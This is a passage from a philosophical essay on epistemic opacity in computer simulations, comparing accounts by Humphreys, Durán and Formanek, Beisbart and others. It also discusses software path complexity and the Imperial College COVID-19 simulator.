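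Beisbart also notes that Durán and Formanek treat validation, which means comparing results with the real system, as a remedy for opacity. But their definition concerns only whether the outcome follows from the model and the starting values, so even a surveyable run could give the wrong sea level.

His more serious objection is that someone could check everything and still lack transparency in the ordinary sense. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked all the relevant calculations in a simulation but may not see how they are connected. For instance, she knows that a variable v is larger than 1 at some step, and that one step earlier v was larger than 0.8 and two other variables were larger than 0.1. But she may not recognise the earlier values as the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone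 wrong.

The example of v is not entirely convincing. To check a step, Susan has to derive the new value from the old ones, so she will almost certainly notice where it came from. But she may well not notice which old values mattered, or whether v would still have passed 1 if another variable had been only 0.05.

The student who has checked all ten steps of the short pendulum run knows that the pendulum started at 60 degrees and ended at 60.6. She found no mistake in the arithmetic, but she can't tell from the steps why the pendulum rises too high. A tenth of a second is too long a step for an accurate result. She can find this out by comparing runs or studying the method, but not by rechecking the ten steps.

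Susan's difficulty with what-if questions depends on how she got her knowledge. If she checked the simulation by redoing every calculation, she can presumably redo them with different numbers. But that would take as long as the first check, and she would not know the answer until she finished.

Beisbart blames a strategy that Durán and Formanek took over from Humphreys. They identify the huge number of steps as what makes simulations hard to know, and they write this cause into the definition. That would be reasonable if it were the only cause. Imbert (2017), however, describes a kind of opacity that arises when experts from several fields run a simulation together and expertise in one field is not enough to understand the whole. The number of steps is not the main problem in such cases.

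### Why the model's sea rises by 0.44 metres

Beisbart starts again from the ordinary meaning of "opaque", on which something is opaque if it resists attempts to know or understand it. He treats this resistance as a disposition, like the fragility of a cup that never breaks, so a simulation can be opaque even if nobody tries to understand it. To decide what is relevant, he asks what people run a simulation for. Their immediate goal is to learn an outcome, so they need to know and understand why the outcome arose. A run is opaque to the extent that this is difficult for average scientists after their first run.

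His example comes from the climate model HadCM3. Gregory and Lowe reported in 2000 that the average sea level in this model rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. One can explain this outcome at three levels.

- A physical explanation starts from the state of the computer's hardware and uses the laws of electric circuits to derive its final state.
- A computational explanation starts from the initial numbers and follows the calculations that the algorithm prescribes, on the assumption that the hardware worked properly.
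- A representational explanation starts from the initial state of the model's ocean and atmosphere and applies the model's equations, on the assumption that the simulation solves them closely enough.

The physical and computational explanations also need a final step that translates voltages or numbers into metres of sea level. Both contain far too much detail for a person to know. Scientists can, however, know the representational explanation. They know the equations and the initial state, and verification can give them good reasons to think that the simulation solves the equations. They then only have to observe that the computer arrived at 0.44 metres. Beisbart concludes that knowing why the outcome arose is not too difficult.

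However, this knowledge only lets the scientists say that the model's sea rose by 0.44 metres because the model began in a certain state and followed certain equations. If the computer had arrived at 0.32 metres from the same starting point, they would have given the same explanation with a different number.

Beisbart's further requirement, understanding, is therefore important. He takes his test for it from the philosopher Alison Hills (2016), who lists six abilities of a person who understands why something is so. Such a person can follow someone else's explanation and give it in her own words. She can infer the outcome from the explanation, and supply the explanation when told the outcome. She can also do both for similar cases, working out how a change in the explanation would change the outcome, and what would have to be different for the outcome to be slightly different.

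Scientists who know the representational explanation can do all of this for the actual outcome, but not for the similar cases. HadCM3 contains a cloud scheme, a set of assumptions about how clouds behave. Nobody can work out unaided how far the sea would have risen under different assumptions, or which changes would have produced a rise of 0.32 metres. The model's equations have no analytic solution, the calculations would take too long to go through, and the hardware is too complicated to predict.

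Climate scientists can change the cloud scheme and run the program again, but Beisbart says this is still difficult because it takes so much computing time. He cites a measurement of about four hours of processor time for a single simulated month in a low-resolution version of HadCM3. At that rate, the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days on one processor. But if computing time is what makes the inference difficult, faster computers would make the same simulation less opaque, even though neither the model nor the scientists had changed.

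Scientists can also learn from many runs of a simulation. Johannes Lenhard describes how they vary it, look at images of the output and gradually get a sense of how the model will respond. Beisbart agrees that this helps to overcome opacity, but points out that it requires a great many runs. Scientists also tend to learn only the direction of a change this way, such as more rain, when they often want an amount. Nor does it prepare them for faulty hardware or a different implementation.

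One of Beisbart's examples is better evidence against relying on reruns than his argument about computing time. Collins and colleagues (2007) varied parameters in their climate simulations and found only small changes in how efficiently the ocean took up heat and in how much the planet warmed. They said the next stage of their work was to understand why. So they could answer several what-if questions but still did not understand the outcome. This supports Beisbart's view that rerunning a simulation is not the same as understanding it, but it also casts some doubt on his test. A scientist who had memorised the outcomes of a thousand reruns could answer many questions about similar cases and might still not understand why the sea rose as it did.

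### What each account gains and loses

Durán and Formanek answer the two questions that Humphreys left open, and they keep his references to an agent and a time. Their definition also bears on whether to believe a result, because scientists who cannot survey a run need some other reason to accept what it produced. Durán and Formanek offer computational reliabilism, the view that belief in a result is justified if the process is reliable. Their definition is narrow, however. It leaves out understanding and applies only to processes that one can read as arguments. This excludes experiments, which, as Beisbart remarks, produce an outcome but do not justify it.

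Beisbart's account applies to any method that has outcomes, including experiments and machine learning. It also describes something that scientists want in practice, which is to understand why an outcome arose. That understanding may help them locate a bug or apply an explanation of the model's ocean to the real one. But opacity in his sense is only loosely connected to trust. Scientists who have thoroughly verified a simulation can be confident that 0.44 metres is the correct outcome of the model and still find that outcome opaque.

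Beisbart calls his concept broader than Durán and Formanek's, but it also leaves out cases that theirs includes. Nobody can check every step of a billion-step simulation of the pendulum released at 5 degrees, so the run is opaque in Durán and Formanek's sense. It is hardly opaque in Beisbart's, because the formula for small swings lets a scientist work out at once how a longer pendulum or a smaller angle would change the motion. Conversely, Susan's simulation is transparent to her on Durán and Formanek's definition, although she lacks the understanding that Beisbart requires.

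Beisbart presents his account as an explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for a more exact concept that replaces a vague one and stays close to it. Humphreys' own work gives this account some support. In 2004 he warned that opacity can lead to a loss of understanding, and in a 2017 paper he and Rafael Alvarado called a representation opaque if humans cannot scrutinise, analyse, interpret and understand it. Beisbart thinks this later definition comes closer to the ordinary meaning but does not suit simulations. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, the cells of a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules. Anyone can understand the grid and the rules, but it is very hard to understand why a given pattern appears.

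In his 2004 remark, Humphreys also treats the loss of understanding as a consequence of opacity, whereas Beisbart makes it part of what opacity is. Durán and Formanek's proposal fits the 2009 definition, because their steps are the elements one must know to check a result. Beisbart's does not fit in this way, because how far the sea would have risen under a different cloud scheme is not an element of the run that gave 0.44 metres. A person could know every element of that run, large or small, and still not know this. Beisbart has therefore replaced Humphreys' concept. Anyone who cites the 2009 definition to complain that nobody understands why a system gave a certain answer is using Beisbart's concept.

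## Contingent and essential opacity

A student who has checked six of the ten steps in the short pendulum run can check the other four. If the run has a billion steps, she will never finish. Humphreys gave a second definition for such cases. A process is essentially opaque to X exactly when it is "impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know all" its epistemically relevant elements.

Let K(X, e, t) mean that X knows element e at time t, and let ◇ stand for "it is possible, given the nature of X, that". With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the two definitions become:

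P is opaque to X at t ⟺ ∃e ∈ E(P): ¬K(X, e, t)

P is essentially opaque to X ⟺ ¬◇ ∃t ∀e ∈ E(P): K(X, e, t)

The second line means that there could not be a time at which X knows every relevant element. Humphreys had no name for opacity that an agent could overcome. The term "contingent opacity" came later, but its definition follows from his two definitions. A process is contingently opaque to X at t if it is opaque to X at t and not essentially opaque to X. San Pedro describes the difference as one between an agent's state of knowledge, which can improve, and her capacities, which limit how far it can improve.

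A process that is essentially opaque to X is opaque to X at every time. If X knew all its relevant elements at some time, it would be possible for X to know them, and the process would not be essentially opaque. The converse does not hold, because a process can be opaque at every time but only contingently. For example, the ten-step run is always opaque to a student who never checks it, although she could have learned its steps in ten minutes.

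Boge and Grünke lose this difference when they put the definition into symbols in *Computer Simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, which is also a chapter of Grünke's dissertation, *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (2022). They replace "impossible" with "at no time", arguing that impossible things never happen, so one can talk about what never happens and avoid commitments about possibility. But many possible things never happen either. Under their formula, the ten-step run is essentially opaque to the student who never gets round to it, which can hardly be what Humphreys meant.

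### Too many steps, or a hidden one

"X cannot know all the elements" is ambiguous. Nobody can read every book in a national library, but it doesn't follow that the library has a book that nobody can read. In the same way, a process may have more elements than X could ever get to know, or it may have a particular element that X could not know at all:

∃e ∈ E(P): ¬◇ ∃t K(X, e, t)

One hidden element of this sort makes a process essentially opaque. But a process with no hidden elements can also be essentially opaque if it has too many elements for an agent to know them all, even though the agent could know any one of them.

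Humphreys' argument from the number and speed of the steps shows only that there are too many for a person to check them all. A person can check any one of the billion steps in the pendulum run in a minute, because each is a short calculation. Beisbart, using a term from Cyrille Imbert, calls this problem global opacity and notes that single computations may be transparent. Nobody can watch a step that lasts a billionth of a second, but a programmer can have the computer store the values and check the step later. So Humphreys claimed more than his argument supports when he wrote that parts of the process had become completely inaccessible to humans.

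Being able to check any single step is useful in practice. Suppose two computers run the billion-step program from the same starting values and end with different angles. Someone who has both records can compare the values halfway through. If the values agree there, the runs must have diverged in the second half, and if they differ, in the first. Repeating this about thirty times narrows the search to a single step before which the records agree and after which they differ. A minute's work then shows which machine made the mistake, which would be impossible if that step were hidden.

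The student could also check a random sample, although she would learn less from it. Checking 3,000 steps would take her about six days, at one step per minute and eight hours a day. If one step in a thousand were wrong, she would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. If only one step in the run were wrong, her chance of finding it would be three in a million, even though that one step might make the result wrong.

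### Kinds of impossibility

Whether a run has too many steps for someone to check depends on what "impossible" means, and Durán and Formanek consider several meanings before settling on one. Epistemologists usually count anything that does not imply a contradiction as possible. A person checking a billion billion additions implies no contradiction, so in this sense the number of steps never makes a run essentially opaque, as long as the run ends.

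One could ask instead what is compatible with being human. This requires an account of the human essence, and philosophers have argued about essences since Aristotle. Durán and Formanek think someone would in the end have to decree which processes are essentially opaque.

Another option is to ask what the laws of nature allow. They object that the answer depends on the physical theory, since Newton's physics and relativity allow different things. A reviewer pointed out that what is physically possible does not depend on which theory people accept. They agreed, but replied that people can find out what is physically possible only through some theory. For simulations, the choice of theory seems irrelevant, because the obstacles to checking a billion steps are how long people live and how quickly they add, and neither theory covers these.

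Durán and Formanek therefore propose a common-sense reading, on which a process is essentially opaque if nobody can check it, given that people have finite minds and act in finite time and space. This is reasonable, but it leaves little room for contingent opacity in their own account. Their definition of plain opacity already includes "can't survey", and they say that essential opacity differs only in that the agent is human. The process is therefore not opaque to a student who has a printout of the ten steps and could check them, even if she has not started. It could be contingently opaque to her only if she lacked access to the steps, for instance if she had no printout.

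The common-sense reading fits Humphreys' view that philosophers of science should go by what people can do in practice. His best reason is that predictions must arrive in time to be used. If a weather simulation took a million years to run, its output would still follow from the equations, but nobody could use it as a forecast. Logicians can measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps grows with its size and ignore how long a real machine takes, but forecasters can't ignore that time. Humphreys compared the change he wanted with one in economics, where some researchers had replaced perfectly rational agents with more realistic ones.

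He was impatient with philosophers who ignored such limits. He called it a "philosophical fantasy" to imagine a computer that calculates every state in no time, as Frigg and Reiss had done in *The Philosophy of Simulation*. He said the same of Manfred Stöckler's remark that people could in principle work out any simulation without computers. But he accepted arguments about what is possible in principle for some purposes, such as showing that nobody could ever know a certain thing. The sentence in which he illustrated the contrast is garbled. He wrote that humans cannot see atoms "in principle" and then that "neither can humans in principle". Durán and Formanek suspect that he meant to write "in practice" in one of the two places.

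The argument from the number of steps is very strong by the practical standard. The largest supercomputers do about 10¹⁸ operations a second. A person who checked one operation a second without stopping would need 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 32 billion years, to check what such a machine does in one second. This is more than twice the age of the universe.

However, a process can be impossible to inspect in practice without being essentially opaque. A customer may be unable to inspect her bank's program because it is a trade secret, and a climate scientist may be unable to check a run because nobody saved the intermediate values. But the bank could publish the program, and the scientist could run the simulation again. Humphreys' phrase "given the nature of X" excludes these obstacles because they come from the agent's circumstances, unlike a short life, slow arithmetic and a limited memory, which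 are limits of the agent herself.

### Notebooks, colleagues and checking programs

It is harder to say whether an agent X's nature includes the tools and people that help her. Most people cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. If notebooks didn't count, the multiplication would be essentially opaque to them, and the concept would apply to ordinary schoolwork. So X should be allowed a notebook, which lets her tick off each step instead of keeping a million additions in mind at once. "Know" then has to include what she has checked and recorded.

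If a colleague has checked a step, the student has his word for it, but she has not checked it herself. A checking program leaves her in a similar position, since she has only its report that it found no error. She can treat both as sources of evidence about the run. Alternatively, one can choose a different X, such as the team or the student together with her computer. Whether opacity counts as contingent or essential depends heavily on this choice.

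The following table is based on each person checking one operation a second, eight hours a day and 220 days a year, for forty years. The last column compares the total with the output of the machine that does 10¹⁸ operations a second.

| Agent X | Operations X could check | Time the machine takes for as many |
|---|---|---|
| One person with a notebook | 250 million | a quarter of a billionth of a second |
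| A team of ten thousand | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 millionths of a second |
| All eight billion people | 2 billion billion | 2 seconds |
| One person and an equally fast checking machine | as many as the run contains | as long as the run lasts |

The team could follow the billion-step pendulum run, if a group knows whatever its members know. But Humphreys is plainly right that no group could follow a large simulation. If everyone on Earth spent a whole career checking one, they would get through two seconds of the run. Julian Newman still denies that simulations are essentially opaque, because he thinks good software engineering can prevent opacity.

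The answer is the opposite in the last row because X includes the checking machine, which removes the limit, much as in Teller's view of the four-colour proof. Beisbart instead suggests that the agent's nature consists of the abilities of an average human being, which excludes the machine. That seems the better reading of Humphreys, because the anthropocentric predicament concerns methods that exceed human abilities and would no longer arise if those methods counted among the abilities.

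Human abilities may also change. San Pedro assumes that an agent's nature stays the same, whereas Boge and Grünke let it vary over time. They reject the alternative of including in an agent's nature every state she could ever reach, because the definition would then reduce to the tautology that something is impossible to know if it is impossible to know. They also mention transhumanism, the project of enhancing humans through technology, as an obvious way for someone to overcome her nature.

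Suppose an implant made a person fast enough to check an entire simulation. According to Boge and Grünke, the run was essentially opaque to her as she was before the operation. On the alternative view, which they reject, the run was never essentially opaque to her, because she could always have been enhanced. Even if the implant let her check a billion operations a second, however, she would need 32 years to check one second of the supercomputer's work.

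### Opacity to every agent

Boge and Grünke also ask whether a process could be opaque to everyone, whatever their abilities. They call this fundamental opacity. Leaving out their symbol for the agent's nature, the definition is:

P is fundamentally opaque ⟺ ∀X ∀t ∃e ∈ E(P): ¬K(X, e, t)

To test for fundamental opacity, they use an idea from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence so vast that nothing, past or future, would be uncertain to it. They need only a modest version of this "Laplacean demon", one that can learn the starting conditions of an algorithm, calculate enormously faster than any human and trace errors due to the hardware or software. Such a demon could work through every step of a climate simulation, so the simulation is not fundamentally opaque, even if it is essentially opaque to humans.

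Boge and Grünke think that working through the steps would give the demon an excellent basis for understanding the simulation, but they do not claim that understanding would be immediate. Their example is the equation for an oscillator that loses energy to friction. The equation alone gives some idea of what the oscillator will do, but someone who has the solutions sees at once that it can behave in three ways, depending on whether the friction is weak, strong or exactly at the threshold between them.

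Their terms differ from those used so far. They call opacity contingent whenever it depends on the abilities of a particular agent or community, so a run that no human could ever check is still contingently opaque. They want to distinguish a limit of human beings from a limit on all knowledge, which is useful because "essential" can easily suggest a limit on all knowledge.

They are not sure there are any undisputed cases of fundamental opacity. Their candidate comes from Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles have exact velocities that no conceivable experiment could discover. If the theory is true, the velocity is a hidden element in the strict sense, and the opacity has nothing to do with the number of steps. They also suspect that trained neural networks could be a source of fundamental opacity.

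The definition works only if X ranges over more than actual people. Boge and Grünke say in a footnote that they will consider only human agents, but then every run too long for any human would be fundamentally opaque, and the demon would be irrelevant. X must therefore include the demon. Because they write "at no time" for "impossible", X must also include agents who merely could exist. Otherwise a ten-step run deleted before anyone looked at it would be fundamentally opaque.

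### Whether any of this is new

If simulations are opaque only because people calculate slowly, one may doubt that their opacity is a philosophical problem. Frigg and Reiss hold more or less this position, though they wrote before Humphreys' 2009 paper and did not discuss opacity in theirs. They argue that verification is a question for mathematicians, once the scientists have decided how close the numbers have to be to the true solution. Validation is not special to simulations either, since one can equally ask whether a model solved with pencil and paper fits the real system. Simulations therefore seem to raise no new problems for philosophers.

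Frigg and Reiss grant that simulations bring new problems, but they regard most of these as mathematical or psychological, and they would presumably have classed human slowness as psychological. They also worry that philosophers who insist on novelty will overlook what simulations could contribute to older debates about models and idealisation.

Humphreys replied that one cannot describe how scientists apply their theories without saying what they can compute. In chemistry, for example, quantum mechanics is the basic theory of molecular energy levels, but chemists can calculate these directly from the theory only for the smallest molecules. For the others they use approximations, and their choice depends on what their computers can carry out. A philosopher who imagines a scientist with unlimited computing power will not understand why the chemists' models look as they do. Humphreys concluded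 that philosophers must ask which idealised knower is right for science, and that the traditional one, who can do whatever is logically possible, is wrong for studying how theories are applied.

The example shows that computing power shapes the models, but not that anything philosophical follows from nobody being able to check the runs. The best evidence for that comes from Frigg and Reiss themselves. They write that if a model solved with a formula disagrees with the data, the fault must lie in the model's assumptions, unless the person solving it made a simple slip. If a simulation disagrees with the data, the fault may lie in the assumptions or in the calculation. Even when it agrees, two errors may have cancelled each other out. This is a case of the physicist Pierre Duhem's well-known problem, that scientists often test several assumptions together and cannot tell which one is to blame,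 but Frigg and Reiss concede that it is new in scientific modelling.

Scientists cannot rule out an error in the calculation because nobody can check the whole run. With this concession, Frigg and Reiss therefore accept a consequence of opacity as a new problem, even though their account treats the calculation as purely mathematical.

Tymoczko asked in 1979 what justifies belief in a calculation that nobody can survey. Humphreys knew this debate but thought its participants had been distracted by the question of whether mathematicians now meant something different by "proof". He added that scientists had used simulations before mathematicians used computers in proofs. He also admitted that nothing in philosophy is entirely new, and left readers to judge how new his questions were. The basic question seems to be Tymoczko's, but Humphreys could claim its wider reach as new, since it had concerned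 a few theorems and now concerned much of the daily work of science.

### A formula for the double pendulum

The two sides also disagreed about what would change if mathematicians found a formula for something that scientists now have to simulate. Frigg and Reiss use the example of a double pendulum, whose weight hangs from an arm with a hinge in it. When the hinge is locked, it swings like an ordinary pendulum and there is a formula for its motion, but when the hinge is free, a computer has to approximate the motion numerically. The symbols in the equation still stand for the same angle, position and momentum. Suppose a mathematician then introduces a new class of functions and shows that one of them solves the equation. Frigg and Reiss think this would be a fine piece of mathematics but would not change how the model relates to the world.

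Humphreys answered that it would, because "the epistemic opacity of the relation between the model and the application would disappear". Frigg and Reiss are talking about what the symbols stand for, which a formula does not change, whereas Humphreys is talking about how people get from the equation to a prediction, which a formula may change a great deal.

However, the formula would help only if people could calculate its values. The sine is useful in the formula for a pendulum because it can be calculated quickly. For an angle of 30 degrees, or 0.5236 radians, the first three terms of the Taylor series give 0.5236 − 0.0239 + 0.0003 = 0.5000. If the new function took a billion steps to calculate, a person would be no better off. A short calculation removes the opacity, so an analytic solution helps only if it provides one.

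Even when a short calculation is available, it may not make the simulation any less opaque. Mathematicians already have an exact solution for large swings of the ordinary pendulum, and someone can use it to work out that the pendulum released at 60 degrees will be at 58.9 degrees on the other side after one second. This gives her good reason to believe the output of the billion-step run, but the run itself is as opaque to her as before, as was the case with San Pedro's formula for small swings.

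If the opacity nevertheless disappears, it must have belonged to something other than the run, most plausibly the question the run was supposed to answer. One could call a question essentially opaque to X if every process X could use to answer it is essentially opaque to X. In this sense, the question of where the pendulum will be after one second is not essentially opaque, although the billion-step run is.

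This makes sense of Humphreys' reply, but it weakens his larger claim. A run can have too many steps for anyone to check even if there is a shorter way to the answer. If a mathematician could find a usable formula for the double pendulum next year, then people lack it today because of gaps in their mathematics, not because of human nature, and the opacity of the question is contingent. To show that the opacity is essential, Humphreys would have to prove that every route to the answer is too long for a human, and counting the steps of one route does not prove this. His claim that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans may well be true of the runs, but his argument does not show that it is true of the questions scientists use them to answer.

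Humphreys' second reply was that computational methods are unavoidable in our era and therefore interesting even if formulas later replace them. Philosophers are still interested in Ptolemy's method of calculating the planets' orbits, for example. That is a good reason to study simulations, but if a method is unavoidable only in our era, this is because of the state of mathematics rather than human nature.

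## What makes software opaque

The billion-step pendulum run repeats one short rule, so it is hard to check only because it is long. Most scientific programs contain thousands of different instructions, often written by several authors over several decades, and a reader can lose track of what a program does long before she runs out of time to check its arithmetic. These causes of opacity call for different remedies, since faster checking doesn't help someone who can't find out why a line is in the program.

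### Paths through a program

Programs test conditions to determine what to do next. An epidemic simulation might check whether a person is under 18, whether the schools are open and whether anyone in the household is ill, with each result changing how it simulates that person. Three yes-or-no checks have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of results, so there are eight paths through this part of the program. Each further check doubles the number of paths, provided that the program always runs it and that any combination of results can occur.

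Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, call the number of possible paths a program's path complexity. They estimate that real programs have about one two-way branch in every ten lines, so a program of 1,000 lines has about 100 branches. If these are independent, the number of paths is

2¹⁰⁰ = (2¹⁰)¹⁰ = 1,024¹⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰.

The following table shows how quickly the number grows, and how long a tester would need at one path per second.

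| Lines | Two-way branches | Paths | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 200 | 20 | about 1 million | 12 days |
| 300 | 30 | about 1.1 billion | 34 years |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 3 trillion times the age of the universe |

Symons and Horner put the practical limit at about 300 lines, which they think a team could test in five to ten years. They reach this estimate by taking 2³⁰ to be roughly 10⁸, but it is slightly more than 10⁹. With the correct value, a team could test about 280 lines in ten years, so the error makes little difference, especially since almost all modern scientific programs have more than 50,000 lines.

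The assumption that the branches are independent matters more. If a program tests each condition only when the previous one was false, 100 conditions produce only 101 paths. Real programs mix both arrangements, and loops add further paths, so the number of lines is at best a rough guide to the number of paths. Still, about 30 independent branches anywhere in a program are enough to make testing every path impractical.

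The number of paths through a program does not determine how many steps a run takes. The pendulum program follows the same path through its rule a billion times, while a 1,000-line program with many paths but no loops carries out at most 1,000 instructions in a run. A person could check those instructions in about 17 hours at one a minute, and the paths the run did not take are not elements of it, so the run is not opaque to her under Humphreys' definition. Path complexity therefore makes the program opaque, not the run. It still affects what people can know about long runs, because they have to rely on tests of other runs, which may have taken different paths.

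Scientists who cannot examine a whole population usually draw a random sample. Symons and Horner deny that this works for software, because standard statistics treats errors as random and the errors in a program depend on its conditions. A program might be correct for every temperature except exactly zero, where a condition leads to a line with a misplaced minus sign. They also calculate that testing whether the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) would take a sample that grows exponentially with the number of paths.

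However, a tester can show that frequent failures are unlikely without knowing the shape of the distribution, if the program gives correct answers on a large random sample of the cases that users will actually enter. The arithmetic is the same as for a random sample of steps in the pendulum run, however many paths the program has. She still won't know where the remaining failures are, and with a simulation she often has no independent answer to compare the output with. So Symons and Horner are right that nobody can say which paths contain the errors, but they underrate sampling.

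They also doubt that automatic testing solves the problem, because the testing program is itself software that needs testing. Programmers can, however, keep the number of paths small. Typical pacemaker software has very few paths by design, because an untested path might disturb the patient's heartbeat. Experimental pacemakers that doctors can control over the internet have far more. How opaque a program is in this respect depends partly on what its makers want it to do and how they build it.

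### Modules, quick fixes and inherited code

Programmers usually divide a large program into modules, parts that each do one job and exchange data in an agreed form. If the 100 branches are spread evenly over ten modules, each module has 1,024 paths. Testing the modules separately then takes 10,240 tests, or less than three hours at one per second. Symons and Alvarado object in *Can we trust Big Data?* (2016) that joining the modules creates new, untested paths, even if each module is reliable alone. The complete program still has 2¹⁰⁰ paths.

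Whether the new paths matter depends on how the modules interact. If a module's output depends only on the data it receives, the path that produced the data doesn't matter, and separate tests can cover everything the modules do. But if one module changes a number that another also uses, or passes a length in metres to one that calculates in feet, the whole program may fail even if every module passes its own tests.

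In a 2010 paper, Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that the parts of a climate model interact too closely for anyone to judge them separately. The atmosphere and the ocean affect each other, so modellers cannot draw a clean boundary between their modules. Lenhard and Winsberg called this "fuzzy modularity" and added two causes from a model's history. One is the kludge, an improvised piece of code that makes the program work although nobody has a principled reason for it. The other is "generative entrenchment", their term for features that a model inherits from earlier models and that are now hard to change.

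Scientists have often built global climate models by combining an ocean model and an atmosphere model that had different grids and coastlines. This mismatch is probably why many such models fail to conserve energy, which modellers then have to correct for when they tune the combined model. If the finished model produces too much rain, the fault may be in how it represents clouds, in the ocean model or in the correction. *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (Newman, 2015) quotes Lenhard and Winsberg's conclusion that climate models are "analytically impenetrable", because scientists cannot trace successes and failures to particular assumptions and have to accept or reject a model as a whole.

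Inherited code causes difficulties outside climate science too. Symons and Alvarado describe old code, written in languages no longer in use, that still works although no current user knows exactly how. Rewriting it may cost too much, and engineers cannot simply switch off a flight control system while they work out what the old parts do. Writing new code around them is often easier. Knowledge of a program can disappear quickly as its developers leave. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* cites figures showing that, on average, only a fifth of the original developers are still on a project five years after the software comes into use, and none after ten.

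Small decisions that nobody remembers can change a program's results. Symons and Horner give the example of nbody6, a widely used program that simulates gravitational attraction between bodies. Its roughly 30,000 lines mix numbers of different precision in about 10,000 places, and removing these mixtures changes the results. They also cite Hatton's (1997) study of about 15 scientific programs with at least 50,000 lines each. The programs' results were accurate to one significant digit at most. At that precision, a reactor coolant reported at 500 degrees could be anywhere between 400 and 600.

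### Hidden details and divided work

Programmers also make software opaque on purpose. A programmer who needs the sine of an angle can call a ready-made function without seeing how it does the calculation. Durán and Formanek call this "information hiding", a term they take from Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute (2007), who distinguish it from the simplifications scientists make in their models. A physicist who ignores air resistance leaves it out of the calculation, but the computer still carries out the steps that the programmer ignores, and an error in them would affect her result.

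Hiding details lets people divide the work. The programmer relies on whoever wrote the sine function, and the climate scientist relies on the programmer. De Prony's human calculators divided their work too, but the mathematician in charge could check all of it. According to *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Charles Babbage modeled his calculating engine on this arrangement. Each part would work blindly, on principles a trained mathematician could follow.

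The essay contrasts this with Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where Smith wrote that the number of people who help to provide for an ordinary labourer "exceeds all computation". Nobody surveys that whole process, whereas an overseer can watch every step in Smith's pin factory. Large scientific programs fall between the two. Their makers share an aim and a budget, but possibly none of them understands all of the physics, the numerical methods and the code. Such specialisation also occurs outside software. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, points out that the telescope came out of several crafts and fields of knowledge.

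### Newman's case that better engineering is the cure

In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* (2015), Newman accepts Lenhard and Winsberg's description of climate models but argues that large programs are opaque because of their design, not their size. He agrees that nobody could check every path through such a program, but thinks this is unnecessary if the software is well designed. If the modules are manageable and their connections are clear, programmers can find and correct errors and add new parts safely. He thinks nothing about complex systems prevents modellers from working this way, so he considers the opacity contingent, not essential.

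On this view, a kludge is a defect that has not yet appeared. Software engineers speak of "technical debt" because a shortcut saves work at first but adds more work later, through errors and maintenance. Newman's main evidence that structure matters is a study by Li and colleagues (2011), who examined the defect records of a large commercial system through six releases over 17 years. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to persist from one release to the next. Eighty per cent of these defects were in 20 per cent of the components, which tended to stay defect-prone.

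A defect in several places needs several corrections, which explains some of the first figure but hardly all of it. The study therefore supports Newman's claim that errors are hardest to deal with where components depend on one another. It gives less support to his claim that good engineering would remove the opacity. It covers one commercial system, which was not a simulation, and cannot show how a better design would have performed. The long survival of the trouble spots may even suggest that professional programmers cannot easily get rid of them.

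Newman also mentions Pipitone and Easterbrook's (2012) study of climate models as a sign that not all such models are impenetrable. They compared three climate models with three open-source projects by defect density, the number of defects relative to the amount of code, and the climate models did well. But this measure counts only the defects that people notice and record, and climate modellers may put up with flaws that other programmers would report. Pipitone and Easterbrook discuss such differences themselves. More importantly, defect density doesn't address Lenhard and Winsberg's complaint, because a model without any programming errors could still leave scientists unable to say whether the clouds or the ocean accounts for the excess rain.

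Durán and Formanek reply to Newman that good engineering also creates opacity. The modular design he recommends works by hiding information, so a programmer who uses it may be unable to relate her program to what happens in the machine. They consider some of this opacity unavoidable.

This is true, but a programmer who distrusts the sine function can usually read its code or test it. She cannot, however, open every module and follow everything it does in a long run. Newman wants people to be able to find and correct errors, while Durán and Formanek's definition requires that they can check every step. A well-designed climate model could meet his demand but not theirs. Newman's argument therefore does not refute Humphreys' claim that the runs are essentially opaque, but it does mean that modellers cannot use the number of steps as an excuse for code that nobody understands.

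### The Imperial College COVID-19 simulator

Most of these causes were present in a simulator that researchers at Imperial College London used to predict the effects of school closures, social distancing and other measures against COVID-19. In mid-March 2020 it predicted half a million deaths in the United Kingdom if the government took no such measures, and the press reported that its results had been decisive in British policy. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* assesses the publicly available code from that spring, but not the epidemiology, against an international standard for software engineering, in the strict form that applies where failures could cause deaths.

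The code seems to have grown from a program that one developer wrote in the early 2000s. By 2020 it had about 10,000 executable statements in some 30 files, with half of them in a single file. At one statement a minute, someone could read them all in about 21 working days. The code's length was therefore not the main obstacle to understanding it, although a run could execute the same statements a great many times.

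The arrangement of the code was a greater problem. About half the code had extremely high McCabe complexity, a common measure of how many decisions a program contains. The assessment explains it as the number of distinct paths, but McCabe's measure counts only independent ones, as Symons and Horner had noted. A row of 100 two-way branches scores 101, although it has 1.3 × 10³⁰ paths, so the score alone does not show how many paths the simulator had. Most of the complexity came from deeply nested conditions, where the program tests one condition only if another has a certain result. Nesting keeps the number of paths down, but a reader has to remember a chain of conditions to know when a line runs.

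This fits Newman's diagnosis better than Durán and Formanek's reply. The simulator's main file was hard to read because it exposed too much detail at once, and dividing it into modules would have let a reader deal with one decision at a time. Better engineering would not have simplified everything, however. Users had to enter 40 to 50 items of data, such as populations, regional boundaries and the dates of each measure, and according to the assessment, some of this complexity is unavoidable in a model that compares so many measures.

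The team also seemed to be moving the program to the programming language R and replacing large parts of its statistical code with functions from a public library. This makes the program shorter and easier to read. However, nobody is formally responsible for ensuring that the library's functions are correct, so users of the new version depend on strangers for calculations they no longer see.

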